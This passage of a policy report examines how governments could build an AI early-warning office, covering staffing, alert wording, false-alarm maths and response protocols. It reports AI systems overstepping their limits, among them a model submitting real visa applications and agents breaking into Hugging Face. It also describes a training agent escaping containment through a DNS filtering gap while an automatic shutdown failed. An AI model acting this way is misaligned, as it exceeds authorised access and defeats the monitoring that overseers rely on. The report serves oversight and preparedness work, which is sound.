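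The plan's most original idea is to preserve the government's lead time. It defines a "breakout timeline" as the time someone would need to train, from scratch, a system equal to the best in existence. Contingency planners would work out how long the government needs to prepare, and regulators would restrict AI development enough to preserve that time. Its example is 18 months to match GPT-4, which many models passed long ago, but the principle is sound because a government that cannot get earlier warning can sometimes slow AI development instead. The plan is weaker on organisation. The Observatory and the indicators belong to separate lines of effort, and the executive summary gives no staffing or budget for either.

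The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a more modest plan in November 2025. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers propose making CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, the lead agency for AI risks. The National Security Council and the White House science office would jointly run a working group of agencies, which would report regularly to Congress. Egan and colleagues estimate that CAISI needs $59.2 million a year, compared with the $10–20 million it received in 2025. Their plan would give the government better information and more experts, but a working group that meets occasionally cannot monitor AI risks continuously.

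The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 memo, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, would give the same center more direct access to the president than any other proposal does. By law, its director would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks. The director could put items in the president's daily intelligence brief, issue "Critical AI Threat Warnings" and call emergency meetings of the National Security Council's senior committees. However, the memo assigns most of the staff to research and security testing, and only 10–15% to risk assessment, management, coordination and diplomacy combined. The center would therefore have very few people to compare its laboratory results with other evidence.

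The council that Easterly proposed in the Oman Observer in August 2026 would meet every week. Technical leaders from the AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials would discuss the most dangerous plausible explanation of recent events and what to do if it were true. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario, and one White House official would have to decide what to do next. Easterly modelled the council on a collaboration with technology companies that she oversaw at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), though she says that collaboration lacked "cadence and consequence".

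She thinks the council needs no new agency or law, which makes it the quickest of the four to set up. But senior people with other jobs cannot read hundreds of incident reports before each meeting. The Cold War Watch Committee could meet weekly because it had a staff of 25 to prepare the evidence.

| | Harris and colleagues | Egan and colleagues | Federation of American Scientists | Easterly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
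| Location | New observatory, no host named in the summary | Commerce Department, with a working group led from the White House | Commerce Department | No new agency; answers to the White House |
| Members | Observatory staff, plus a task force of agencies | The center's staff and other agencies | 80–150 technical staff, plus others | Company technical leaders, intelligence and security officials |
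| Rhythm | Continuing monitoring | Regular reports to Congress | Warnings when needed, yearly reports to Congress | Weekly |
| Authority | Monitoring only; a separate regulator would follow | Coordinates agencies | Can call emergency meetings | The White House official can order tests and start an emergency response |
| Yearly cost | Not in the summary | $59.2 million | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | No figure |
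| Access | Not specified in the summary | Voluntary at first, with a plan for compulsory sharing | Model weights, on highly secure computers | Company evidence and secret intelligence together |

### What became of them

No administration has created the Observatory. The testing center received new duties but little new money. According to ABC News, its director was out within days of being hired in April 2026, and his successor resigned after a few months. The June executive order gave the National Security Council no role, although Egan and colleagues had wanted it to lead jointly.

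The Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force that President Trump announced on 4 October 2026, matches part of Easterly's idea more closely. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Clayton would lead it and that it would report to Trump and his chief of staff. The other members named were the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) instead described Clayton and the trade commission's chairman as joint heads. Someone should settle whether it has one leader or two before an emergency, because two leaders can each assume that the other has told the president.

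The Force has told companies to disclose incidents immediately. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". One reason for the demand was an incident at the State Department. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice version of a government form, but it would not load. The model found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the Force then asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to design a process for reporting such incidents.

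The Force therefore has senior members, access to the president and some influence over companies, but it is not yet a warning office. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that it adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to answer its main questions. Its mandate also mixes warning with promotion, since Trump created it partly "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Officials with that task may hesitate to report that the leading American model is dangerous.

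### Britain and Europe

In March 2023, the UK government proposed a central team to monitor AI risks and scan for new ones. By early 2024, it had begun recruiting for the team in the science ministry. The team was mainly meant to help regulators find gaps in their coverage.

Britain also has a good host for a warning office. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, in the Cabinet Office, already combines reports from different agencies into assessments for the prime minister and other ministers. A small AI team there could read secret intelligence and AISI's test results together, while AISI remained a scientific body. Another precedent is the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, which sits inside MI5 but has staff from many departments and agencies. It sets the international terrorism threat level independently of ministers.

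The EU has the opposite problem. Its AI Office can compel companies to answer questions, but the EU's intelligence analysts depend mostly on what member states choose to send them. In 2024, former Finnish president Sauli Niinistö recommended a full European intelligence cooperation service, but governments have long been reluctant to share secrets through Brussels. An EU warning office would probably have to work mainly from company records and public evidence. Officials seconded from a few willing countries could check its conclusions against their countries' intelligence.

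### An intelligence agency, a civilian institute or the leader's office

Critics of the June executive order objected to letting the NSA, an intelligence agency, decide which models the government should review. OpenAI published a rival plan the same week, and Khan (2026) examined it line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

OpenAI wants the Commerce Department's center to become the main federal evaluator, with a director who reports to a cabinet member. It argues that elected governments should decide how fast AI develops and that they need independent technical advice to do so. Under the plan, the most capable models would have to be evaluated before release, and developers would publish the findings. A civilian agency suits this openness much better than the NSA does.

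OpenAI is not neutral, however. Khan points out that the evaluator it proposes could not block a release, and that a developer could release anyway if the evaluator missed its deadline. The center would also develop its methods with the companies it tests. She argues that whoever defines how AI self-improvement is measured in effect defines what counts as dangerous. A company might prefer a civilian evaluator partly because it expects that evaluator to be weak.

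The NSA already has secure computers, skilled hackers and staff with security clearances, which a civilian center would take years to acquire. It can also compare an American test with intercepted messages about a foreign project. But its director also commands US Cyber Command, which attacks foreign networks as well as defending American ones. If a new model found a serious flaw in widely used software, the director would have a reason to tell everyone to repair it, but might also have a reason to keep it secret. The agency's interest in cyber operations could also crowd out other subjects, such as loss of control over AI.

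This dispute is about who should test models. A warning office needs to read the test results, whoever produces them, but it does not need to run the tests. Horizon suggests that some testing could move to the Energy Department's national laboratories, which have weapons experts and classified facilities. If testing may be split among three departments, that is a good reason to put the warning office outside all three.

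The leader's office is the obvious alternative. It can settle arguments between departments, and warnings can reach it without passing through layers of managers who might soften them. The danger is political pressure, which critics already fear as the testing center moves closer to the White House. Such offices are also small and change quickly. Horizon reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which led much of the drafting of the June order, has a few dozen people and that several AI specialists had recently left.

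On balance, the best place is a small civilian office close to the leader and protected by law. Congress created the National Cyber Director's post by law and could create a warning officer's post the same way. The officer could serve a fixed term of, say, five years, and send every formal warning to the congressional intelligence committees as well as the president. A president could still ignore a warning but would find it harder to hide it. The staff would need clearance to read foreign intelligence but should have no power to order spying on domestic companies.

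### A warning officer or every analyst

The United States had a National Intelligence Officer for Warning for about three decades. Stansfield Turner, then Director of Central Intelligence, created the post in the late 1970s. Egypt and Syria's 1973 attack had surprised both Israel and American analysts, and the House intelligence committee had complained that no senior official was responsible for warning.

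The post was most useful when its holder disagreed with everyone else. On 25 July 1990, Charles Allen, who then held it, put the chance of Iraqi military action against Kuwait at more than 60%. Many officials thought Saddam Hussein was bluffing to get money or concessions. Allen issued a second, more urgent warning on 1 August, and Iraq invaded the next day, before the administration had changed course. Allen could issue warnings but had no power to make anyone respond to them. The post had existed for more than a decade when the 1992 panel found that nobody below the Director of Central Intelligence was accountable for warning.

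James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, abolished the post in 2011 on the grounds that warning belonged to all the national intelligence officers, each of whom covered a region or subject, and to the analysts who worked with them. This argument has some merit, because a separate officer can give specialists an excuse to leave warning to somebody else. American agencies also warned of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine months ahead, when the post no longer existed.

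That success is a weak argument against an AI warning officer, because hundreds of analysts already studied the Russian military and the tanks were visible by satellite. The principle that every analyst should warn works only when some analysts already cover the subject where the danger arises. With AI, a tester may know that a model can break into a network, an engineer may know that the company has given it internet access, and an intelligence officer may know that foreign spies are trying to steal it. The three work for different organisations, and two of them are not intelligence analysts.

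A government should therefore give every tester and analyst a duty to pass on worrying evidence, and give one officer a duty to put it together and answer for the result. Unlike Allen, the officer should be able to demand a written reply within a fixed time. The officer should not also run the testing institute or the Super Intelligence Force, because somebody managing a large organisation will neglect warning in quiet months.

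### Companies as sources and subjects

Easterly has good reason to want the companies involved, since their engineers understand the systems better than any official does and can quickly explain why a frightening log entry is harmless. She says her work at CISA showed that fierce competitors will cooperate on security. That experience is encouraging, but it comes mostly from attacks on the companies by outsiders, whereas in the summer of 2026 the companies' own systems carried out the attacks.

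A company has several reasons to steer an assessment of its own model. Anthropic, for instance, filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, and a government finding that its models were dangerous could cost its shareholders a great deal. Companies also have reasons to stay away. Egan and colleagues mention a developer whose lawyers reportedly advised against working with the government on tests for chemical, biological and similar weapons because of the legal risk. Rivals working together may also hide their newest methods from each other.

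Current American arrangements bring industry very close to the job of judging AI emergencies. The Force asked the president's science and technology advisers for its main report on AI risks. Horizon lists Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and the investor Marc Andreessen among those advisers. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, adds that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. Such a body might write good standards, but it would be poorly placed to decide whether one of its members had caused an emergency.

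American air crash investigations offer a better model. The National Transportation Safety Board invites the airline and the aircraft's manufacturer to help establish the facts, because it needs their expertise. The companies can submit their own conclusions, but they take no part in the Board's analysis or its decision on the probable cause. However, a manufacturer that expects lawsuits can still influence which facts investigators look at.

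For AI, the weekly meeting could have two halves. In the first, company engineers would present evidence and answer questions, one company at a time if trade secrets were involved. They would then leave, and officials would write the assessment. A company could see the factual passages about itself, correct mistakes and attach a written objection. The company should have no vote and no right to delay a warning. In an emergency, the officer might have to skip the company's review.

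Independent experts should attend the first half too. METR's staff or a university researcher could challenge a company's explanation in a way most officials could not. They would need clearances for some meetings and have to declare any money they received from the companies.

### Who to hire

The office needs people who can judge evidence more than it needs people who can build models. An AI analyst should be able to read a test report and notice, for example, that the evaluators gave the model too little time. An intelligence analyst should know how reliable a source is and what a foreign government might want outsiders to believe. Specialists in cybersecurity and biology can say whether an ability matters outside a laboratory. Somebody also has to maintain the chronology and the list of indicators, dull work that busy analysts tend to put off.

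Companies pay AI experts far more than governments do. OpenAI suggested using the faster hiring rules that Congress gave the office that hands out semiconductor subsidies, but Khan notes that these speed up hiring without closing the pay gap. She also thinks staff will almost unavoidably move between companies and the government, because so few people elsewhere have the skills. The office should bar new staff from working on matters involving their former employers for a year or two, and require them to give up their shares. Because there are only a handful of leading companies, the bar will sometimes exclude the best-informed analyst from a discussion.

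The June memorandum on AI in national security ordered a reserve of vetted outside experts whom agencies can call on, according to Horizon. A warning office could borrow experts from this reserve in rare specialties such as virus design. The office should have them cleared in advance, since a security clearance can take months and an emergency may last only days.

A permanent watch is expensive because filling one post around the clock takes about five people. A week has 168 hours, and one person covers about 33 of them after allowing for holidays, sickness and training. A new office can avoid this expense by asking an existing operations centre to take calls at night and phone an analyst at home.

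### A minimal design and a fuller one

The headcounts below are illustrative. The smaller design assumes that a testing institute and the intelligence agencies already exist and will share what they have.

| Role | Minimal | Fuller | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning officer and deputies | 2 | 3 | Issue warnings, brief the leader, demand replies |
| AI analysts | 4 | 14 | Compare tests, incidents and research |
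| Foreign intelligence analysts | 2 | 10 | Follow foreign projects and attempts at theft |
| Cyber, biology and infrastructure specialists | Borrowed | 8 | Judge what an ability would mean in practice |
| Liaison staff | 2 | 6 | Deal with companies, institutes and allies |
| Round-the-clock watch | On-call rota | 10 | Keep two chairs filled at all times |
| Full-time challengers | None | 3 | Argue against the office's main view |
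| Records and editing | 1 | 3 | Maintain the chronology and indicators |
| Law, security and administration | 1 | 3 | Protect secrets and handle agreements |
| **Total** | **12** | **60** | |

If each person costs $300,000 a year, including office space and secure equipment, the minimal design would cost $3.6 million a year and the fuller one $18 million. Even the fuller design would cost less than a third of what Egan and colleagues want for the testing center. The ten people on watch would cost $3 million, nearly as much as the whole minimal office.

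In the minimal design, ten of the staff would share on-call duty, each carrying the phone one week in ten. One of the deputies should come from the testing institute, to keep its scientists involved. The design's main weakness is that two or three resignations could leave a subject uncovered. The office would also have no full-time challengers, so the warning officer would have to assign a different analyst each week to argue that the others were wrong.

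The fuller design suits a country with leading AI companies and large intelligence agencies, which in practice means the United States and perhaps Britain. Even there, starting with twelve people makes sense. An office of sixty would spend much of its first year on recruitment and clearances, and might produce long reports just because it had the staff to write them. The government could expand the office if its staff regularly left incident reports unread for more than a week, or if night calls became common. A country with no frontier developer could manage with four or five people if it had a written agreement with a larger ally to receive warnings as soon as the ally's own ministers did.

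## Issuing warnings: products, wording and false alarms

A twelve-person office would find nothing urgent in most weeks. Its routine has to keep staff attentive through those weeks and still let them reach a minister within the hour when something is urgent. The example week below is invented and loosely based on the Cold War Watch Committee's weekly routine.

### A week in the office

On Monday morning the analysts sort everything that has arrived since Friday. This week there are about forty items, including two company incident reports, a test result from the national AI institute and a police report that criminals have been testing AI agents on a hospital's computers. The analysts enter each item in the chronology and compare it with the indicators. Most items match none of them. The police report partly matches an indicator the office wrote a year ago, which is that criminals are testing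 AI agents on at least three hospitals.

On Tuesday they try to prove the match wrong. They ask the police how they know the intruders are AI agents and not ordinary scripts, and they ask several AI companies to look for accounts behaving the same way. They also add to Wednesday's agenda one item that matches no indicator but puzzles two people.

The Wednesday meeting takes two hours. Everyone writes down a probability before anyone speaks, so that junior analysts can't copy the warning officer. The person whose turn it is to disagree then speaks first. *The Defense Warning Network* (2013), a US Department of Defense directive, notes that standard analysis often discounts minority opinions. Allowing dissent doesn't seem to be enough to produce it. American agencies could add dissenting views to the Alert Memorandum, an urgent warning they introduced in 1974, but they rarely did, according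 to *National Intelligence Warning*, a declassified article on the memorandum's early years. The office can make disagreement routine by printing the highest and lowest probabilities beside the agreed one, with a sentence explaining each.

On Thursday the people who supplied the facts check the draft, and on Friday the office sends out a one-page bulletin. Bulletins like this are easy to do badly. In a 1974 CIA memorandum, *Intelligence Warning*, the agency's director, William Colby, wrote that the Watch Committee's weekly reports had been of "little, if any" value to policymakers, because they mostly reported that nothing threatening was happening. Grabo valued the same reports as proof that somebody had looked for threats. The two views are compatible if the weekly bulletin, which the minister doesn't need to read, goes to officials who work on AI every day and lists which indicators changed,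 which stayed the same and which the office could not check.

Colby created the Alert Memorandum to warn senior policymakers, after the agencies had reported signs of the 1973 surprise attack on Israel but nobody had turned them into a clear warning. Any agency could propose a memorandum. The author normally consulted the other agencies but could skip this if time was short, and had to state how much consultation had taken place. The agencies issued about 24 memoranda in the first two years, with none in eight of those months. These covered the whole world, so an office that covers only AI should probably issue fewer. Under a related CIA procedure, the official responsible for warning could send an emergency notice straight to the president, copying in the director at the same time. An AI warning officer needs the same permission in writing.

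In the hypothetical week, the police call on Thursday night to report the same agents at two more hospitals. Their report satisfies the indicator, so the warning officer sends an alert without waiting until Friday.

### What the alert contains

| Part | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Criminals use AI agents to shut down many hospitals at once |
| Evidence for | Police have seen agents probing three hospitals since Monday |
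| Evidence against | The agents have damaged nothing, and criminals often test tools that they never use |
| Probability | 14% in the next three months, up from 2%; individual analysts ranged from 6% to 25% |
| Lead time | Two to ten weeks |
| Unknown | Who runs the agents, and whether they can beat a well-maintained network |
| Decision | Whether to pay hospitals to disconnect old equipment and add security staff for three months |
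| Steps under way | Three AI companies are searching for the accounts; next update in seven days |

The warning states the probability as a number because readers interpret words differently. British intelligence analysts use "realistic possibility" for a chance of roughly 40–50%, but a minister who didn't know this might well guess 10%. The number also needs to refer to a definite event within a stated period, or nobody can use it or check it later. Giving the old figure next to the new one shows the minister how the estimate has changed.

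Proctor found that older writers on warning wanted it to produce action, while current practitioners mostly want it to produce a decision, even if that decision is to do nothing. The newer view suits AI better, because the responses are expensive and the evidence is often thin. An official who wants to persuade a minister will also be tempted to leave out contrary evidence, so the alert states the decision to be made without recommending an answer.

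Colby's memorandum also advised analysts to warn when an adversary began to consider force as a serious option. He pointed out that in some cases, such as Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974, leaders decided to use force only just before using it, so no spy could have found evidence of a firm decision earlier. Similarly, the criminals may not have decided to attack any hospital, and a company may not decide to let AI run its research until the week it does so. An office that waits for proof of a decision will therefore usually warn too late.

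Proctor thinks that putting a warning in the closing paragraph of a standard report is mostly a way to avoid later blame. He suggests that the best person to deliver a warning may be the official who briefs the leader every day and already has the leader's trust, even if someone else knows the subject better.

### The Five Eyes statement of June 2026

On 22 June 2026 the heads of six Five Eyes cyber security agencies published a joint warning about AI. The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The original text, the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), is about three pages long. In its most quoted passage, the agencies say they expect frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both cyber attack and defence. They add, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

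The agencies addressed the statement to leaders, especially company boards and executives. They asked organisations to cut unnecessary connections to their systems, install security updates faster, deal with software that its makers no longer support, restrict access, and rehearse for a breach. They also urged them to use AI in their own defence. These requests are the best part of the statement because a bank or hospital could start on most of them the next day.

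The prediction is much weaker because the agencies did not say what would happen within months, how likely it was or how they knew, so readers supplied their own answers. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took the statement to mean that advanced hacking models would be widely available to the public within the year. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* applied the timeline to the attacks themselves. The USSC, a research centre in Sydney, called the attacks "devastating" in its summary, a word the agencies never used. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, told CyberScoop that the warning underscored how close China was to matching American AI, though the statement does not mention China.

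Security specialists also disagreed about the statement. John Strand, who spent 15 years in Five Eyes intelligence work, told ClearanceJobs (2026) that people were "horribly behind" in understanding how fast AI could carry out an attack. Steven Swift of the security company Suzu Labs called the statement fear-mongering and said the abilities it described already existed. The agencies had partly conceded this by writing that adversaries were already using AI. Swift still thought it would be a win if talk of AI persuaded organisations to fix weaknesses they had neglected for years.

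The agencies could have given some evidence. The British government's April announcement of an open letter to business leaders on the same subject had cited AISI's analysis of models such as Anthropic's Mythos, according to wired-gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026).

A year earlier, one of the signatories, the NCSC, had published a much more precise warning. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* used standard terms that each stand for a range of probabilities. In it, the NCSC judged that fully automated, advanced cyberattacks were "unlikely to 2027", which means a chance of about 25–35%. In June 2026 the agencies did not say whether that judgement had changed. The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them, which suggests that the judgement should have changed. A board could have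 planned around a sentence such as "we thought this unlikely before 2027, and now think it more likely than not".

In the agencies' defence, officials from five countries had to agree on every word, and vague words are easier to agree on. Most of their advice was also worth following however likely the danger was. But a company deciding whether to spend $50 million on replacing old systems this year instead of next needed a clearer idea of how likely it was.

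### How likely is likely enough?

The probability that justifies a warning depends on what the protection costs. Suppose that protective action costs C and would avert a loss L, and that the probability of the danger is p. Doing nothing costs p × L on average, while acting costs C whether or not the danger is real. Acting is cheaper when

p × L > C, or p > C/L

In the hospital example, three months of emergency measures might cost $500 million and avert a loss of $10 billion, so C/L is 5%. The normal chance of an attack is 2% per quarter, which is too low to justify the measures. Now suppose that the indicator appears in 80% of the quarters in which an attack is coming and in 10% of the others. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an attack once the indicator has appeared:

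(0.02 × 0.8) ÷ (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.016 ÷ 0.114 ≈ 14%

This is well above 5%, so the office should warn, even though about six out of seven such alarms will be false. The average costs show why:

| Policy | Measures, per quarter | Losses from attacks, per quarter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | $0 | $200 million | $200 million |
| Always act | $500 million | $0 | $500 million |
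| Act when the indicator appears | $57 million | $40 million | $97 million |

Acting on a mostly wrong indicator cuts the average cost by half.

The minister should set C/L, since it depends on how to value patients' lives against a budget. The office can help by estimating how well the measures would work. If they would avert only a third of the $10 billion loss, the threshold rises to 15% and the same alarm falls just short of justifying action.

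The rule is much less useful for the worst dangers. If losing control of AI would cost $100 trillion and a protective measure costs $10 billion, the threshold for warning is a 0.01% chance. Nobody can reliably tell a 0.01% chance from a 0.001% one, so an office that followed the rule might warn constantly. Governments should guard against such dangers with permanent precautions, and the office should warn only when new evidence multiplies the probability.

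### What false alarms do to belief

With these numbers, the indicator appears about once every two years, and about one alarm in sixteen is correct. A warning officer who served for five years would have a 72% chance of never issuing a correct alarm.

When Proctor analysed what scholars and practitioners say about the timing of warnings, "cry wolf" stood out for how often it came up. Even a sensible minister would lose faith after repeated false alarms, though people usually attribute the problem to irritation or laziness. Suppose she initially thinks the indicator is equally likely to work as described or to be worthless. At the first alarm, she would put the chance of attack at 8%, halfway between the 14% for a working indicator and the 2% for a worthless one. Each false alarm makes it a little more likely that the indicator is worthless. After nine in a row, she would put the chance of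 attack at the next alarm below 5%, and she should stop acting on the indicator. Yet even if the indicator works as described, there is about a one in four chance that the first nine alarms will all be false.

The best data on the effects of false alarms come from weather forecasting. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where the recent share of false alarms had been higher, presumably because people there had become slower to take shelter. The effect on governments may be smaller, since ministers have advisers and more time to think. AI warnings are too rare for anyone to measure this effect.

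An office can protect its credibility by stating in every alert how many similar alarms it expects to be false. It can also warn in stages. Patton and his colleagues first expressed a general sense of unease, then warned that war might be near if certain further steps followed, and issued an unconditional warning only when they were convinced. Patton also thought that making rival agencies agree on each warning reduced false alarms.

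A second indicator would probably do more good than careful wording. If another indicator of the same quality appeared, and had a separate cause, the probability of an attack would rise from 14% to about 57%. Acting only when both appeared would miss 36% of attacks instead of 20%, but it would reduce the average quarterly cost from $97 million to $83 million. This works only if the second indicator comes early enough. If it takes six weeks to arrive and the attack comes in four, an office that waits for it will not issue a warning before the attack.

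### Public warning levels

A published level, such as one on the Institute for Security and Technology's scale from 0 to 5, saves readers from calculating the risk themselves. It is most useful when a change in level is a signal for particular people to act. The United States used a colour-coded scale for terrorism from 2002 to 2011. It never fell below yellow, the middle of its five colours, and it gave most citizens a reason to worry but little they could do. The government replaced it with alerts that expire on a stated date unless officials renew them.

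Most people could do little in response to a national AI warning level. A hospital or a cloud provider could do more, so an office might publish separate levels for a few industries, each with its own list of precautions. Proctor adds that readers may think nobody is watching if an office warns only when a threat crosses a threshold, while constant small updates teach them to ignore the office. Printing the date of the latest review beside an unchanged level would help show readers that the office is still watching, without sending them more updates.

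### Warnings that few people may read

Intelligence warnings normally go to a few senior people who can order a response. That suits a threat the army will deal with. In the hospital example, though, hundreds of computer managers without security clearances have to disconnect the machines.

American agencies have long used a partial solution called a tearline. The author writes the secret version above a line and, below it, a version for wider release that omits the details that would expose a source. The office should write both versions at the same time, because waiting to clear a secret document for release can take longer than the warning's lead time.

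Removing the details risks leaving something like the Five Eyes statement. The office can avoid this by keeping the probability, citing public tests that point the same way, and describing in general terms what it has held back. For example, citing "police reports that we cannot publish" is more informative than not mentioning the evidence at all. The office must also withhold some facts even if no source is at risk, such as the details of the cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December.

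### When a warning speeds up a race

A warning that AI is dangerous can make governments want more of it. Garbarino concluded from the Five Eyes statement that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure needed access to advanced American models to find weaknesses before adversaries did. The Five Eyes agencies themselves told defenders to adopt AI because attackers had. This is reasonable advice, but officials in Beijing could read the same statement and reach the same conclusion about Chinese models.

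Officials told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that the fast rise of Chinese and Japanese models helped explain the urgency. Axios also argued that each US attempt to protect its lead gives rivals another reason to work around it. That month the Commerce Department had restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, and the Japanese company Sakana AI was advertising a system with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". This doesn't prove that the statement sped anything up, since the companies and governments involved were already competing hard.

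Warning officers can still avoid making things worse. They should report what AI can do separately from who is ahead, and give evidence that a rival is behind as much prominence as evidence that it is catching up. Someone in the office should also read each draft as a foreign government would. If the danger threatens both sides, as AI attacks on hospitals would, the office could offer the rival a version of the warning. That version should describe the precautions but leave out how the attack works, because the rival's own hackers could use those details.

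## Agreeing in advance what a warning sets off

A minister who receives the hospital alert needs to know whether the decision is hers, when she must make it and what her options are. If nobody has settled this beforehand, she will spend the first few days finding out.

The alert should go to one named person, with a deputy, because members of a committee can each wait for the others. Easterly's plan makes one White House official accountable for this reason. The deadline for a decision is the lead time minus the time needed to carry out the response. The hospital alert gave two to ten weeks of warning. If hospitals need ten days to disconnect old equipment and bring in extra staff, the minister has to answer within four days in case the warning is only two weeks. The office can do this calculation for every scenario on its list. If the result is negative, the government needs a faster response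 or an earlier indicator.

Preparing the options takes the most work. Somebody has to find the money, draft the instruction to hospitals, check that the minister has the power to issue it, and ask hospital managers which machines they can do without.

By 2025, governments had done little to agree in advance how they would respond to a warning about loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, considered the detection, escalation and containment stages of an emergency. Detection relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, which few outsiders checked. Companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a risk, and there were no clear thresholds for when an incident should start an emergency response. Containment could fail if an AI system gained control of significant resources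 before anyone noticed.

Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. They recommend that developers write escalation protocols, rehearse them regularly and prepare containment measures that work quickly. They also recommend that governments track computing resources, consider mandatory incident reports, protect whistleblowers and coordinate with one another. This leaves most of the escalation work to developers. But governments need protocols too, because a company can stop its own model but can't brief every hospital or restrict a rival's model.

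### What a government can do, and how fast

| Response | Authority | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model further | The company's consent in the US; the AI Act in the EU | Days to arrange, then up to 30 days under the US framework |
| Brief hospitals, banks and utilities | None, apart from permission to share secrets | Hours to brief them, up to a year for repairs |
| Ask a company to limit access to vetted users | The company's consent | Hours or days |
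| Require an export licence | US export control law | Less than a day |
| Restrict or withdraw a model in the EU | The AI Act | Probably weeks |
| Order a company to shut down a model | No US law written for the purpose | Hours, if the power existed |

The first three are cheap enough to start on weak evidence, and a government can do them all at once, but they still need upkeep. The June executive order created a clearinghouse, later called Gold Eagle, through which AI developers and infrastructure operators would find and repair software flaws together. According to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), officials reduced it in August to a service that sorts reports and removes duplicates. The law firm also warned that legal protections for companies that share information about vulnerabilities would expire on 30 September unless Congress acted. A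 response plan should list such dates, because a law it depends on may lapse after the plan is written.

### The June export restriction

The US government had no prepared procedure when it restricted a frontier model in June 2026. On 12 June, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to that model or the related Mythos 5. Anthropic had no easy way to sort users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening (Kahn, 2026).

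The government cited national security but was vague about the danger. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says that another company had apparently told officials about a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws, which foreign adversaries might exploit. The executive order had just set up voluntary testing for this kind of problem, but the agencies had not had time to start it. The order gave the Commerce Department only a consultative role in designing the tests.

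According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), the ban covered citizens of allied countries and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The models can also help defenders find and repair flaws, so any bank using them for this, whether in London, Tokyo or the United States, lost its tool just when American officials were most worried about attacks.

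The restriction ended in stages. In late June the government let Anthropic redeploy Mythos 5 to some users (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). His notice of withdrawal referred to "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong people (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The word "now" suggests that something had changed, but Lutnick did not explain what in either statement.

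If the loophole was as serious as officials feared, 18 days of disruption may have been justified. The speed was impressive. But an order prepared in advance would have stated what Anthropic had to fix, exempted trusted defenders and given allies some notice.

In *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026), Democratic congressman Ted Lieu complains that the government had no option between doing nothing and a shutdown felt around the world. This is slightly overstated, because officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW. Such a request is a useful middle option, but it works only if the company agrees. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a clear and transparent legal process, in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

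### OpenAI's pause in September

When one of its models got out in September, OpenAI had a written rule, which it had adopted after the Hugging Face intrusion and described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

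On 20 September, an agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and used the gap to send a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the run should have ended about two hours earlier.

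OpenAI handled the next step better. In its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe, it had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Because the first assumption had failed, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system again, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause ended on 1 October, after the company added two independent layers of blocking, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported.

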